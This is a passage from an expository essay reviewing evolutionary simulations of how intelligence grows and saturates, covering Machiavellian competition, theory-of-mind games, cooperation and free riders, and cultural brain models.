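- In the dormant phase almost nothing happens. A male who can learn strategies but has nowhere to store them pays for his ability and gets nothing for it, and the same is true of one who has storage but can't learn. Both traits have to appear by mutation, and last long enough for their carriers to learn something useful. With realistic settings this takes 5,000 to 25,000 generations, or 100,000 to 500,000 years at 20 years a generation. Larger populations get there sooner because they produce more mutations.
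- In the explosive phase males learn from one another, strategies accumulate, and any further increase in learning ability or capacity brings more matings. Both traits rise quickly, capacity faster than learning ability, and reach substantial levels within 5,000 to 10,000 generations.
- In the saturation phase growth stops.

In one set of runs with a maximum capacity of 64, Gavrilets and Vose varied how many females a male could fertilise if he won every contest. The first three columns below give their settings and the resulting averages 8,000 generations after the explosion. The last column gives the result of applying their cost formula to those averages.

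| Matings of a male who wins every contest | Average capacity (maximum 64) | Average learning ability (maximum 1) | Children lost to the cost of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.0 | 0.36 | about 11% |
| 10 | 54.5 | 0.33 | about 10% |
| 5 | 47.5 | 0.30 | about 8% |

Cutting the top male's matings to a quarter lowered capacity by only a sixth. One reason is that few males win every contest, and selection depends more on how much an ordinary male gains from a small improvement. In the model, a male who raises his share of wins from 50 to 51 per cent gets about 9 per cent more matings when the top prize is 20, and about 5 per cent more when it is 5. His gain therefore falls by roughly half when the top prize falls by three quarters.

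That reward is the same however much the average male knows. The growth reinforces itself because there is more and more to learn. Extra brain capacity is worthless at first because there are no strategies to learn, but once males know many, there are enough to fill a larger brain.

In their abstract, Gavrilets and Vose attribute saturation to the costs of large brains. Their results fit this explanation for learning ability, which settled where the loss in survival balanced the gain in matings. But they report that capacity kept rising until it reached the highest level the program allowed, 64, although the averages in their table are somewhat lower. A rise that ends at a programmed maximum doesn't show where capacity would have stopped without one.

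Raising the maximum would not settle the matter either. The survival formula uses capacity as a fraction of the maximum, so a brain at full capacity reduces survival by about 12 per cent whether it holds 16 strategies or 64. On average, each strategy therefore reduces survival by a quarter as much when the maximum is 64 as when it is 16. Gavrilets and Vose found that populations evolved more capacity when the maximum was higher, but the formula makes this easier. A test for limitless growth would have to remove the maximum and give each additional unit of capacity its own survival penalty.

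The penalty for learning ability follows the same formula as the penalty for capacity, so learning ability must have stopped increasing so much earlier for lack of benefit. A male surrounded by others who use the same strategies will pick them up even if he learns slowly, and learning faster is little use to him once his brain is full. Returns to one part of intelligence, learning ability, therefore diminished during a runaway increase in another, capacity.

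The strategies became simpler during the explosion, which surprised the researchers. Complex strategies helped their users more, but simple ones were easier to learn and spread faster, so they displaced the complex ones. Males therefore learned more strategies, but not more complex ones. This fits poorly with the usual view that competition makes scheming increasingly sophisticated.

Gavrilets and Vose also suggested that intelligence may decline in modern societies, where social success no longer brings as many children and everyone encounters many ideas. Lisa Zyga (2006), in *The evolution of intelligence, and why our brains have shrunk*, linked this to the recent fall in human brain size and quoted Gavrilets as saying that he had not expected this prediction. But the support for the prediction comes from comparing runs of the model with different settings. Gavrilets and Vose did not report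 a run in which the reward for social success fell after a large brain had evolved, and they warned against applying the model directly to human history.

The simulation also leaves open Alexander's question of why only hominins went through such a change. Food, predators and climate enter the model only as a cap on population size, so it assumes ecological dominance. Gavrilets told Zyga that he found Alexander's answer persuasive but that others would strongly disagree. The model does show that rivalry for mates can produce a long wait followed by rapid growth, without any environmental change to trigger it.

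### The counting argument

The males in Gavrilets and Vose's model accumulate strategies, whereas Agüera y Arcas's argument is about keeping track of people. In his example, a student with 20 classmates has 20 relationships of their own to follow (first order), plus the classmates' 20 × 20 = 400 (second order). He says the next order runs into the thousands. If it covers what each classmate thinks of those 400 relationships, it adds 8,000 items, and the order after that adds 160,000. In general, order k adds about 20 to the power k.

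By the same calculation, a larger brain would achieve little. If the brain needed for order k grows as 20 to the power k, each additional order takes a brain 20 times larger. A brain three times larger, roughly the difference between a human and a great ape, gains only log 3 / log 20, or a little over a third of an order. If each order brought the same number of extra offspring, the reward per gram of brain would fall by a factor of 20 at every step. To keep it constant, each order would have to bring 20 times as many extra offspring as the one before.

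Having more companions also increases the mental work, though less steeply. Doubling the number of acquaintances from 20 to 40 raises the number of relationships between them from 400 to 1,600, so a brain that had to store them all would need to be four times as large. Again, these figures measure only the work. The number of offspring gained from it depends on what is at stake, and an animal quarrelling over a piece of fruit can win no more than the fruit, even with perfect foresight.

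Brains can't be tracking every possible relationship. Agüera y Arcas reports Dunbar's estimates that monkeys manage one level of theory of mind and other apes two, while Neanderthals may have reached four, near the lower end of the range for modern adults. If brains tracked every relationship, going from two levels to four would require a brain 400 times larger. People evidently ignore most of the possible combinations and follow the few that matter, and Agüera y Arcas allows for many shortcuts.

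Shortcuts make higher orders manageable, but they weaken the argument that social life requires an ever larger brain. If a person only needs to know who is angry with whom this week, the load no longer multiplies by 20 at each order. Proponents would need to show that taking shortcuts reduces the number of offspring people have, and that the reduction grows as everyone else becomes better at social reasoning.

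### How many levels of theory of mind pay

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis by simulating games between players with different orders of theory of mind, to see how much an extra order helps. A zero-order player only looks for patterns in what its opponent does. A first-order player considers the game from its opponent's position and works out what the opponent will expect. A second-order player allows for an opponent who does the same.

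The simplest game was rock–paper–scissors. Suppose Ann has mostly been playing rock. A zero-order opponent notices this and plays paper. If Ann is a first-order player, she expects paper and plays scissors. A second-order opponent expects scissors and plays rock. If Ann is a third-order player, she expects rock and plays paper, the same move the zero-order opponent chose without any theory of mind. Because there are only three possible moves, deep reasoning soon leads to the same choices as shallow reasoning.

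De Weerd and colleagues therefore added two versions with five moves. In one, each move lost to exactly one other, so a player who predicted the opponent correctly had a single best reply. In the other, each move lost to two others, which made an opponent's choices less revealing. The fourth game required planning. Each player had tokens numbered 1 to 5 and played one per round, using each only once. The higher token won the round. Playing the 5 early ensured that a player did not lose that round but left weaker tokens for the rest.

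The pattern was similar in all four games. First-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents who reasoned less deeply, but third-order players gained much less from their extra level. In these games, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent, so deeper reasoning helps only when opponents have habits to exploit. People do have such habits, since experiments have found that they are poor at producing random sequences.

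In these contests, one player's gain was the other's loss. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found the same limit in a simulation of trade. First-order agents made better offers than agents with no theory of mind. Second-order agents did better still because they took account of competing offers, but returns diminished above the second order.

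Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, then asked which levels of reasoning would survive natural selection. They created five types of player, from level 0 to level 4, each of which assumes that its opponent reasons less deeply than it does. Every type played every other in long series of games, with each pairing repeated 500 times. They used the average scores to simulate evolution, with higher-scoring types becoming more common.

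Devaine and colleagues used hide and seek as their competitive game. The deeper reasoner won in every pairing, but its winnings shrank as the gap between the players widened. A level 4 player gained less from a level 0 opponent than one might expect, because it had more possibilities to consider and predicted less accurately. They call this an "informational cost", which comes from the difficulty of the inference and not from the energy a brain uses.

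When only hide and seek counted, level 0 died out first, then level 1 and so on, until level 4 had taken over the whole population. This is the clearest support for the arms race in any of these simulations. But level 4 was the highest level the simulation allowed, so the result has the same weakness as the rise in capacity in Gavrilets and Vose's model. Players at the same level also predicted each other no better than chance, so once everyone was at level 4, their ability no longer helped them to find or to hide.

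The two research groups' results are compatible. De Weerd and colleagues found that the advantage of each extra order soon became small. Devaine and colleagues' evolutionary simulation imposed no penalty for extra levels, so the deepest reasoners needed only a slight advantage to take over. If each level also required more brain tissue, selection would stop favoring deeper reasoning once its advantage no longer outweighed the disadvantage of that tissue.

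A species might also face strong social competition but be unable to respond to it. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) studied seven primate species in *Reading wild minds* and contrasted the Machiavellian hypothesis with what they call cognitive scaffolding. On this view, theory of mind builds on general cognitive capacity, and a species can develop it only as far as that capacity allows.

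A later paper, *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024), used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share or to pass and let the pot grow. Perfect reasoners who work backwards from the last move end the game at once, so both usually earn less than two players who think less far ahead and pass for a while. In the paper's simulation, players who reasoned only a limited number of steps ahead flourished under natural selection, provided, among other conditions, that players could make mistakes in their reasoning.

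Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau also had their five types play battle of the sexes, a cooperative game in which both players do best if they coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. Level 0 soon disappeared and the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2, so evolution did not favour the deepest reasoners. Level 1 players coordinated badly with each other but did very well with a more sophisticated partner, and reasoning above level 2 brought no further gain. Two level 2 players coordinated well because one mistook its partner for level 0 and the other mistook its partner for level 1.

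## Cooperation: reciprocity, joint work and free riders

In most cooperation, unlike in the battle of the sexes game, an animal can profit by leaving the work to others. It may accept food and never return the favour, or hang back while its companions run down the prey. Intelligence can help an animal detect cheats or cheat others, and it can also make joint work more productive. Whether these effects raise the return to intelligence depends on who gets the benefit.

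Game theorists study the temptation to cheat with two simple games, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) used versions of both games in a simulation of how intelligence evolves. The table shows the points a player receives in those versions.

| Moves | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
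|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 2 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma represents help that leaves the giver worse off and benefits only the receiver, such as sharing food. The snowdrift game represents a job that benefits both players, such as a joint hunt. It is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

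In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does. Two players who meet only once therefore both do best to defect, and they get 2 points each instead of the 6 each they would get if both cooperated. In the snowdrift game, the better move is the opposite of the partner's, so a population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. With 50 players and these payoffs, the two do equally well when 23 per cent cooperate.

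When the same players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other has done. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Pavlov repeats its own last move if that earned enough points, and otherwise switches. Such strategies take memory and calculation, unlike always cooperating or always defecting.

### Networks that could grow

*Does it pay to be clever?* (Freiberger, 2012) describes simulations in which the mathematician Martin Nowak had computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and reproduce according to their scores. Defection took over, then cooperation, then defection again. McNally and colleagues later replaced the programs with small neural networks whose size could evolve.

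Each network used its own payoff and its partner's from the previous round to calculate its probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to 10 cognitive nodes, which did the calculation, and up to 10 context nodes, which provided memory by each storing the last state of one cognitive node. Intelligence was measured by the number of these nodes. A network with none of them repeated its first move in every round.

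Each population had 50 networks, and every network played repeatedly against all the others. A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus 0.01 for each node. The largest possible network therefore lost only 0.2 points, whereas mutual cooperation yielded 4 points more than mutual defection in both games. Fitter networks left more offspring, and mutations occasionally added a node, removed one or changed the strength of a connection. McNally and colleagues ran each game 10 times, for 50,000 generations each time.

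The networks evolved versions of tit-for-tat and Pavlov by themselves, along with subtler strategies. Some forgave one defection but not two. Some cooperated until the partner had defected a few times and then always defected. Others built trust by cooperating at first and then began to defect.

### Selection in bursts

McNally and colleagues measured how strongly fitness was associated with the number of nodes in every generation. Since they had already subtracted the penalty for nodes, this shows whether larger networks did better on balance. The measure also rises when the networks in a population differ more in size, so it isn't quite the gain per node.

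Selection for intelligence was strongest while cooperation was rising from the level expected when players meet only once. That level is zero in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, selection peaked when cooperation was just above 23 per cent. Andrew Jackson told Freiberger that selection for larger brains was strongest when groups were "first beginning to start cooperating".

This follows from the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Among networks that always defect, tit-for-tat earns 2 points a round after its opening move, the same as a defector with no nodes. Among networks that always cooperate, it earns 6, the same as a cooperator with no nodes. In both populations, the nodes carry a penalty without raising the payoff. They are useful in a mixed population, where a network that can tell partners apart can cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

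For a while this process reinforces itself, because discriminating networks cooperate when they meet, which gives other discriminating networks more cooperative partners. But once cooperation is common enough, unconditional cooperators can spread. They avoid the penalty for extra nodes, and they also make fewer mistakes, because in this model a network whose move depends on its partner's is more error-prone than one that always does the same thing. As they spread, defectors or cleverer cheats can exploit them, and cooperation falls again.

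Selection for intelligence was not strongest when nearly everyone cooperated, as it would have been if the return to intelligence always rose with cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent populations tended to cooperate less. The rank correlation between average intelligence and the frequency of cooperation was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the snowdrift game it was 0.009, or practically zero. Intelligence made cooperation more variable, however, and the highest levels of cooperation occurred among intelligent networks.

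The same simulation provides better evidence for an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence was stronger when more of the population played like tit-for-tat or Pavlov, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.24. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.32 when at least half of all moves were cooperative. When cooperation was rarer, they were slightly negative, and selection for intelligence came from strategies that mostly defected but still responded to the partner. McNally and colleagues conclude that complex strategies create selection for complex strategies that can beat them.

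Clever companions can increase the reward for cleverness, as a runaway requires, but only while the mixture of strategies that produces the effect lasts. The arms race came in episodes, among networks limited to 20 nodes. McNally and colleagues suggest that in nature intelligence would make new social behaviours possible, which could perpetuate the race and lead to "ever-greater levels of intelligence". They could not test this with their networks, because each population played a single game throughout and had no new behaviours to discover.

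### The free-rider objection

In a two-player game, a player can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate, without harming anyone else. In a group of ten, a member that stops contributing in order to punish one free rider also harms the eight who did their part.

In the earlier example, ten hunters shared their meat equally, and their cleverness required no extra food. Suppose instead that a mental ability lets one hunter bring in 5 extra units of food, but the additional brain tissue uses 1 unit of that hunter's own food. The group gains 4 units. The hunter receives only 0.5 of the 5 extra units and so ends up 0.5 worse off, while each of the nine companions is 0.5 better off. The companions are freeriders, who take a share of what the group produces without bearing the burden of producing it.

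If all ten had the ability, each would get 5 units and give up 1, leaving it 4 units better off than if none had it. But any of them could save 1 unit by lacking the ability, and would lose only 0.5. Selection therefore removes an ability that would benefit everyone. More intelligent companions don't change this, because each individual still gets only 0.5 from its own ability.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, found the same effect in a model that includes the energy needs of brain tissue. Individuals in the model use skills to get food, either alone or with a partner of the same age, and need brain tissue to acquire and keep those skills. Smaller brains evolved when individuals did more of this work with a partner, because each could rely on the other's skill. González-Forero and Gardner comment that "cooperation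 invites cheating". Cooperation between two individuals was enough to produce this effect in their model.

Joint work may not require much intelligence. New Caledonian crows make tools and are among the most intelligent birds. Jelbert, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*, found that these crows could solve a task together without understanding how a partner contributed. The crows seem to have applied what they had learned earlier.

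The objection holds only if members have to divide the benefit, as they do with meat. If one animal works out how to make a better tool, it still gets the full benefit of the idea when nine others use it too, though they may benefit without having worked it out themselves.

### Kinship, and partners who make each other more useful

An animal that feeds its relatives helps copies of its own genes to spread, so the food its companions eat is not entirely lost to it. In *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, dos Santos and West (2018) work out when this is enough. In a population that already cooperates, an ability that adds B units to the common stock of a group of n, at a cost of d to its bearer, begins to spread if

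(B/n)[1 + (n − 1)r] > d,

where r is the average relatedness between the bearer and its companions. In the group of ten, this becomes 0.5(1 + 9r) > 1, so the ability spreads if r is greater than 1/9. First cousins, with a relatedness of 1/8, just pass. If a group of 20 shared the same 5 units, the threshold would be about 0.16 and first cousins would no longer be close enough.

Even this overstates how much kinship helps, because relatives who stay together also compete for the same places to live and breed. Dos Santos and West adjust the condition for this competition in a simple life cycle, in which some adults survive each season and some of the young move away. Under their formula, the adjusted relatedness in a group of ten can never exceed 1/11, so the ability would not spread in that life cycle, however rarely the young left home.

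Kinship can also remove the need for the intelligence that reciprocity requires. McNally and colleagues point out that among close relatives unconditional cooperation may take over the whole population, as it has in some of the most cooperative insects, so that no one needs to remember who has helped whom. A moderate degree of kinship might therefore favour useful abilities that individuals share with others, while a high degree weakens selection for the ability to detect cheats.

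The main interest of dos Santos and West's model is what happens after an ability has begun to spread. They wanted to explain how cooperation among early humans survived the change from small bands of relatives to larger groups of mostly unrelated people. They propose that intelligent cooperators may achieve more together than the sum of what each could achieve alone, for example by planning a hunt and anticipating one another's movements.

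In dos Santos and West's model, each individual has one probability of cooperating and another of developing better cognition, and both evolve. A parameter sets the synergy, which is the additional benefit that clever cooperators produce together. With their illustrative values, and a group of ten unrelated individuals who all cooperate, better cognition returns 0.04 units to its bearer when nobody else has it and 0.34 units, more than eight times as much, when everybody has it.

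If better cognition carries a penalty of 0.06 units, it can't start to spread among unrelated individuals, but a relatedness of slightly less than 0.06 is enough. Once it is common, it persists even if relatedness falls to zero. Cooperation also becomes more secure, because a cooperator's own share of its contribution rises from 0.06 units to 0.22. In simulations lasting a million generations, dos Santos and West cut relatedness to 1/100 halfway through. Cooperation and cognition both survived where the gains from cognition were large enough. Where cognition was absent and the direct benefits were too small, defectors took over.

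In this model, the same improvement is worth more to an individual when its companions are more intelligent. Of the models discussed so far, this one comes closest to the claim that cooperation makes returns to intelligence rise. But it cannot show that they rise without limit, because cognition in the model is a single improvement that an individual either develops or does not, and the feedback ends when everyone has it. A second improvement would continue the feedback only if it brought its own synergy, and the model doesn't cover that case.

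The synergy is also an assumption. Dos Santos and West propose testing for it among living hunter-gatherers by checking whether parties of ten skilled hunters succeed more than twice as often as parties of five. But hunters in a small party may find it easier to slack unobserved, which would make the larger party look better even without synergy.

### Contests between groups

A group of free riders may lose its territory to a group whose members contribute. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) compares the effect of such contests with that of joint work against nature, such as hunting large animals or driving off predators. In both cases, group members share the benefits equally, but each bears the burden of its own effort. Groups that do badly die out, and the offspring of more successful groups replace them.

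Gavrilets used collaborative ability, written α, as a stand-in for intelligence. If n members each make an effort x, their combined effort is

n^α × x.

When α is 1, the efforts of eight members simply add up to 8x. At 0.5 they total less than 3x, and at 1.2 about 12x. Collaborative ability therefore creates the kind of synergy that dos Santos and West describe.

In work against nature, the group has to reach a certain level of combined effort to have a good chance of success. Let b be the benefit to each member, c the cost of a unit of effort, and X the combined effort that gives an even chance. Members contribute only if

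(b/cX) × n^(α − 1) > 1.

With eight members, b and c both equal to 1 and X equal to 2, α has to exceed about 1.33. Gavrilets started many of his simulated populations at 0.4. At that level nobody contributes, so being better at collaborating is useless and selection acts against it. In these simulations, collaborative ability evolved only if groups were small, costs were low, benefits were large and the animals were already good collaborators at the start.

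Contests between groups don't have this obstacle, because success depends on a group's effort relative to its rival's. When all groups make little effort, a small increase gives a group a large advantage, so some members always contribute, though not necessarily many. With eight members and b equal to 1, the population splits into two genetically different types if α is below about 0.86. Roughly one member in each group does the fighting and the others free ride. Gavrilets compares this with chimpanzees, among whom a few "impact hunters" and "impact patrollers" provide most of the effort. When α is above the threshold, every member contributes.

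Gavrilets then let collaborative ability evolve, at a price. Each unit of it lowers fitness by a fraction s. He found that in contests between groups it increases until it reaches

α* = 1/s − (n − 1)/ln n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a group of eight and s equal to 0.2, it stops at about 1.6. If s is 0.4, it does not evolve and the population splits into contributors and free riders. The formula thus predicts a definite end to the growth of intelligence, even under the conditions in which cooperation favours it most.

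Rearranging the formula shows that growth stops where s/(1 − sα) equals (ln n)/(n − 1). The left side is the proportional loss of fitness from slightly more ability, which increases with α. The right side is the proportional gain, which does not depend on α, so a member gains as much from a small improvement among poor collaborators as among excellent ones. Because the loss rises while the gain stays constant, the limit comes from the same arithmetic as in a race between rivals.

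In Gavrilets's model, a larger group weakens selection for collaborative ability, because each member has less influence on how well the group works together. With s still at 0.2, the stopping point is about 2.8 in a group of four, and in a group of 20 collaborative ability doesn't evolve at all. Agüera y Arcas proposed the opposite, that a larger troop would force its members' brains to grow further.

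Once contests between groups have raised collaborative ability, groups can also use it for hunting and other work against nature, which selects for it further. Gavrilets therefore thinks that fighting between groups came first and big-game hunting later, whereas Alexander had argued the reverse. This further selection also has a limit, because a group that nearly always succeeds has little left to gain from working together better.

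The effect of contests between groups depends on how often groups replace one another. In Gavrilets's model this happens every generation, and he leaves open whether his results would hold if it happened less often. He also notes that even when competition is strong, the costs, the benefits and the starting level of ability must all fall in a suitable range. In González-Forero and Gardner's simulations, a good deal of cooperation combined with fairly frequent contests between groups could lead to an arms race in brain size that produced no stable large brain. Brain sizes cycled or collapsed. Food became so hard to win from large-brained rivals that individuals did better to put less energy into growth and reproduce early.

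### Unequal shares

The free-rider objection is so damaging because it assumes equal sharing, but real groups need not share equally. In the group of ten, the clever member breaks even if it receives 1 of the 5 extra units instead of 0.5. The other nine then split the remaining 4 units and get about 0.44 each. If the clever member could leave for another group, the others would do better to give it the larger share than to lose it.

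Reputation extends partner choice to animals that have not dealt with each other before, since a useful and generous partner may attract others that have only watched it or heard about it. Partner choice and reputation would have mattered a great deal if early humans had to forage together to feed themselves. Michael Tomasello and colleagues proposed that they did, and that this need shaped human skills and motives for cooperation. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) combines this proposal with the idea that the skills began in infants who had to win care from several adults.

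Intelligence is also useful for choosing partners, because an animal has to judge who is worth choosing. McNally and colleagues think their results may extend to partner choice, reputation and punishment. *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) tries to explain why reciprocity between unrelated animals is rare, even though models suggest that it should be about as stable as cooperation between kin. It proposes that reciprocity is stable only if animals can reliably detect each other's intentions, which is difficult, especially when a partner can gain by deceiving them.

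Partner choice rewards an animal for being more useful than the available alternatives. If only one of ten hunters has a useful ability, that hunter can ask for twice the usual share. Once all ten have it, none can ask for more than a tenth, although others may refuse to hunt with anyone who lacks it. Partner choice can therefore spread an ability through a population and keep it there without making the next improvement more valuable than the last.

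A clever animal may also take a larger share without its companions' consent. Dos Santos and West added this to their model by letting individuals with better cognition exploit the others. Better cognition then spread much more easily, even among unrelated individuals, provided there was enough cooperation to exploit. It could persist even if it added nothing to what the group produced. Kinship sometimes hindered it, because the victims were relatives.

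The advantage lasts only while others are easier to fool. In the model, if the exploitation parameter is 1 and cognition adds nothing to the shared stock, a small increase in cognition brings half as much benefit when everyone is clever as when nobody is. The ability can persist even when everyone is clever, because others would exploit any individual that gave it up.

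## Culture: learning from others and the growing stock of knowledge

As an animal's companions become cleverer, it gains less from fooling them but may gain more from learning from them. A chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts by watching a neighbour does not deprive the neighbour of the technique. Biologists call learning from others social learning. In individual learning, an animal finds something out for itself, by trial and error or by reasoning.

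Suppose the members of a group know five useful techniques between them and each has a brain with room for five. A youngster born with room for ten has nothing to fill the extra space but still has to feed the extra tissue. If the group knows fifty techniques, the same youngster can learn twice as many as its companions and will probably leave more offspring. As larger brains spread, the group forgets less and invents more, and the growing stock of knowledge makes a still larger brain worthwhile. In cumulative culture, knowledge and technique build up over generations beyond what any individual, however clever, could invent.

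### The cultural brain hypothesis

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues simulated this feedback in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). They proposed that brains evolved to store and manage useful information of any kind, whether an animal discovers it or learns it from others. A letter in the science review *Inference* (2021) treats the social brain hypothesis as the special case in which the information is about companions.

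The letter also explains why most animals manage with small brains. Genes can supply the right behaviour when each generation lives much as the last one did. When conditions change so fast that the parents' habits are out of date, each animal has to find things out for itself. Copying works best in between, when the elders' knowledge is still useful but genes adapt too slowly.

The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human rates of reproduction. Each individual inherits four traits: the size of its brain, its tendency to learn from others, its tendency to learn from elders other than its parent, and its ability to pick out the best-informed of them. An individual's knowledge is a single number that can't exceed its brain size.

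An individual learner fills a fraction of its brain with knowledge, whatever its companions know. If the fraction is 70 per cent, a brain of size 50 will contain about 35 units of knowledge. A social learner acquires a fraction of what the individual it copies knows. If copying preserves 90 per cent, the child of a parent with 35 units learns about 31.5, and the grandchild about 28. Ordinary copying therefore loses knowledge, but some learners happen to learn more than the individual they copied knew. If the next generation can recognise these lucky learners and copy them, the improvements accumulate.

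Larger brains make an individual more likely to die before it reproduces, and knowledge makes this less likely. For an individual with brain size b and knowledge a, the risk of death is

(b/100)² × e^(−λa/b),

where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival in a given environment. When λ is 1, a brain of size 50 carries a 25 per cent risk if it is empty and a 9 per cent risk if it is full.

Most simulated populations remained individual learners, but a few developed cumulative culture. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a population as having cumulative culture only if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. Populations that began as individual learners reached this point only if copying was almost perfect, whereas an accuracy of about 85 per cent could be enough for those that began as social learners.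 The environment also had to be rich, meaning that a little knowledge greatly improved survival.

The ancestors had to be fairly good at learning alone, because someone has to discover things before others can copy them. In runs that began with social learners, individual learners soon replaced them, and copying became worthwhile again only after these individual learners had built up some knowledge. But if they learned too well alone, they had little reason to copy. This may be why many animals learn from one another but hardly any have cumulative culture.

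Takeoff also depended on the mating system. It was most common when the best-informed individuals had slightly more offspring than the rest, as might happen in a mostly monogamous society or one that shares childcare. When a few individuals had most of the offspring, brains grew quickly at first, but the population came to consist almost uniformly of large-brained individuals who learned on their own. It then had too little variation for social learning to evolve, and often died out.

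The model's formulas show why the growth stops. An individual's number of offspring depends on how much more it knows than the average member of its group. At the setting most favourable to takeoff, knowing ten units more than average brings about 5 per cent more offspring, whether the average is 10 or 60. But the same increase in brain size adds more to the risk of death when brains are already large. If λ is 1 and brains are always full, an increase from 10 to 20 raises the risk from 0.4 to 1.5 per cent, a small loss compared with the gain in offspring. An increase from 60 to 70 raises it from 13 to 18 per cent, which slightly outweighs the gain. Brains can grow larger in a richer environment, but they still stop growing.

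Knowledge thus drives the runaway by giving larger brains more to store, as strategies do in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation. Once there is enough knowledge to fill a brain, adding more does not increase an individual's reward for another unit of capacity. It does benefit the group, because in this model better-informed groups can support more members.

Muthukrishna and colleagues expect knowledge to keep growing after brains reach a limit, for example because large heads make birth too difficult. People can divide the knowledge among themselves, teach it more accurately, or spend longer learning before they have children. If a species that depends on social learning starts to copy less accurately or loses knowledge, selection favours smaller brains again.

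### Cultural drive

Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, reached a similar result with a simulation they had designed before the 2018 paper appeared. They call the feedback "cultural drive". In their model, individuals invent, copy and forget separate behaviours, and groups compete for a fixed supply of food.

There are three main kinds of behaviour. Hunting skills win the group more food at the expense of other groups. Tricks win an individual a larger share of its own group's food. Useless habits, such as wasteful rituals, only use up energy. All three kinds take up memory. More memory requires a larger brain, and parents need more food to raise a larger-brained child.

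Markov and Markov varied the competition between groups by changing the maximum group size. With a maximum of 800, the whole population formed a single group. With a maximum of 40 it split into 20 to 25 groups, and with a maximum of 15 into about 60. The table shows whether a runaway began in the version where learning ability, like memory, requires brain tissue.

| Behaviours available besides useless habits | One group | Groups of up to 40 | Groups of up to 15 |
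|---|---|---|---|
| Tricks only | Yes | In about half the runs | No |
| Hunting skills only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tricks benefit the individual, so they can start a runaway process without rival groups. But they don't help a group compete, and the larger brains they favour slow its reproduction, so strong competition between groups hinders their spread. Hunting skills are subject to the free-rider problem, so they spread only when groups with better hunters displace other groups often enough.

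A mixture of tricks and hunting skills favors larger memories at every level of competition between groups. In a single group, tricks make larger memories worthwhile, and hunting skills then spread into the added memory even though they don't bring any benefit there. When many small groups compete, hunting skills displace the tricks. Markov and Markov suggest that early members of the genus *Homo* had uses for both kinds of skill, since they had begun to scavenge and hunt together while relying less on violence to settle rivalries.

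This runaway also stops. The food needed to raise a child increases steadily with the size of its brain, but extra memory becomes less and less useful, because individuals live only about 27 years and take a long time to fill it. When Markov and Markov doubled the lifespan, individuals knew 36 or 37 behaviours on average instead of 16 or 17, and the runaway was much stronger. They think a longer life would also evolve if the model allowed it, which would add another feedback.

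In the basic version of the model, with a single group and no hunting skills, brains even shrank after reaching their peak. As in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, simple behaviours spread fastest because they fit into whatever memory a learner has left. As simple but effective behaviours accumulated in the culture, a large memory became less useful. The total effectiveness of an individual's behaviours kept rising while brains shrank. By then the average individual knew only about 4 per cent of what the population knew.

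Brains grew larger when learning ability required a lot of brain tissue but worked equally well for simple and complicated behaviours. Simple behaviours then had less of an advantage, and the culture remained more demanding. Markov and Markov propose that human language is such an ability, because it requires elaborate brain circuits but makes difficult ideas much easier to pass on.

Tripling the population also led to larger brains, but tripling the rate of invention made them slightly smaller. Extra members seem to have mattered mainly because they remembered behaviours and passed them on. Experiments with people suggest something similar. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024), knowledge is more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk to one another, and when groups are large or only partly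 connected.

In both simulations, culture can start a runaway, but neither tests whether it could continue forever. The 2018 model treats all knowledge as one quantity and makes the reward depend on being ahead of the group. In the 2020 model, individuals can't improve a behaviour or combine two into a better one, so the model leaves out cumulative improvement, which is the most likely source of rewards that keep rising.

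### Learning from others or outwitting them

The cultural and Machiavellian accounts overlap. Tactics for deceiving a rival can be part of culture, and both Muthukrishna's team and the Markovs regard Gavrilets and Vose's simulation of Machiavellian intelligence as a model of cultural learning. But in a purely Machiavellian race, a neighbour's cleverness is a threat, and the useful response is to think one step further ahead, whereas in the cultural account a knowledgeable neighbour is a source of techniques for any purpose.

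Abilities unrelated to rivalry should then evolve alongside social ones. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They added published reports of deception and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species. Across 62 species, all five abilities were correlated, and a single underlying factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. Tool use was the most closely tied to this factor and deception the least. Group size was clearly correlated only with deception, and that correlation was modest (0.30).

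These results are hard to explain if intelligence is purely social. The cultural account could explain them, but so could a general ability that first evolved for finding food.

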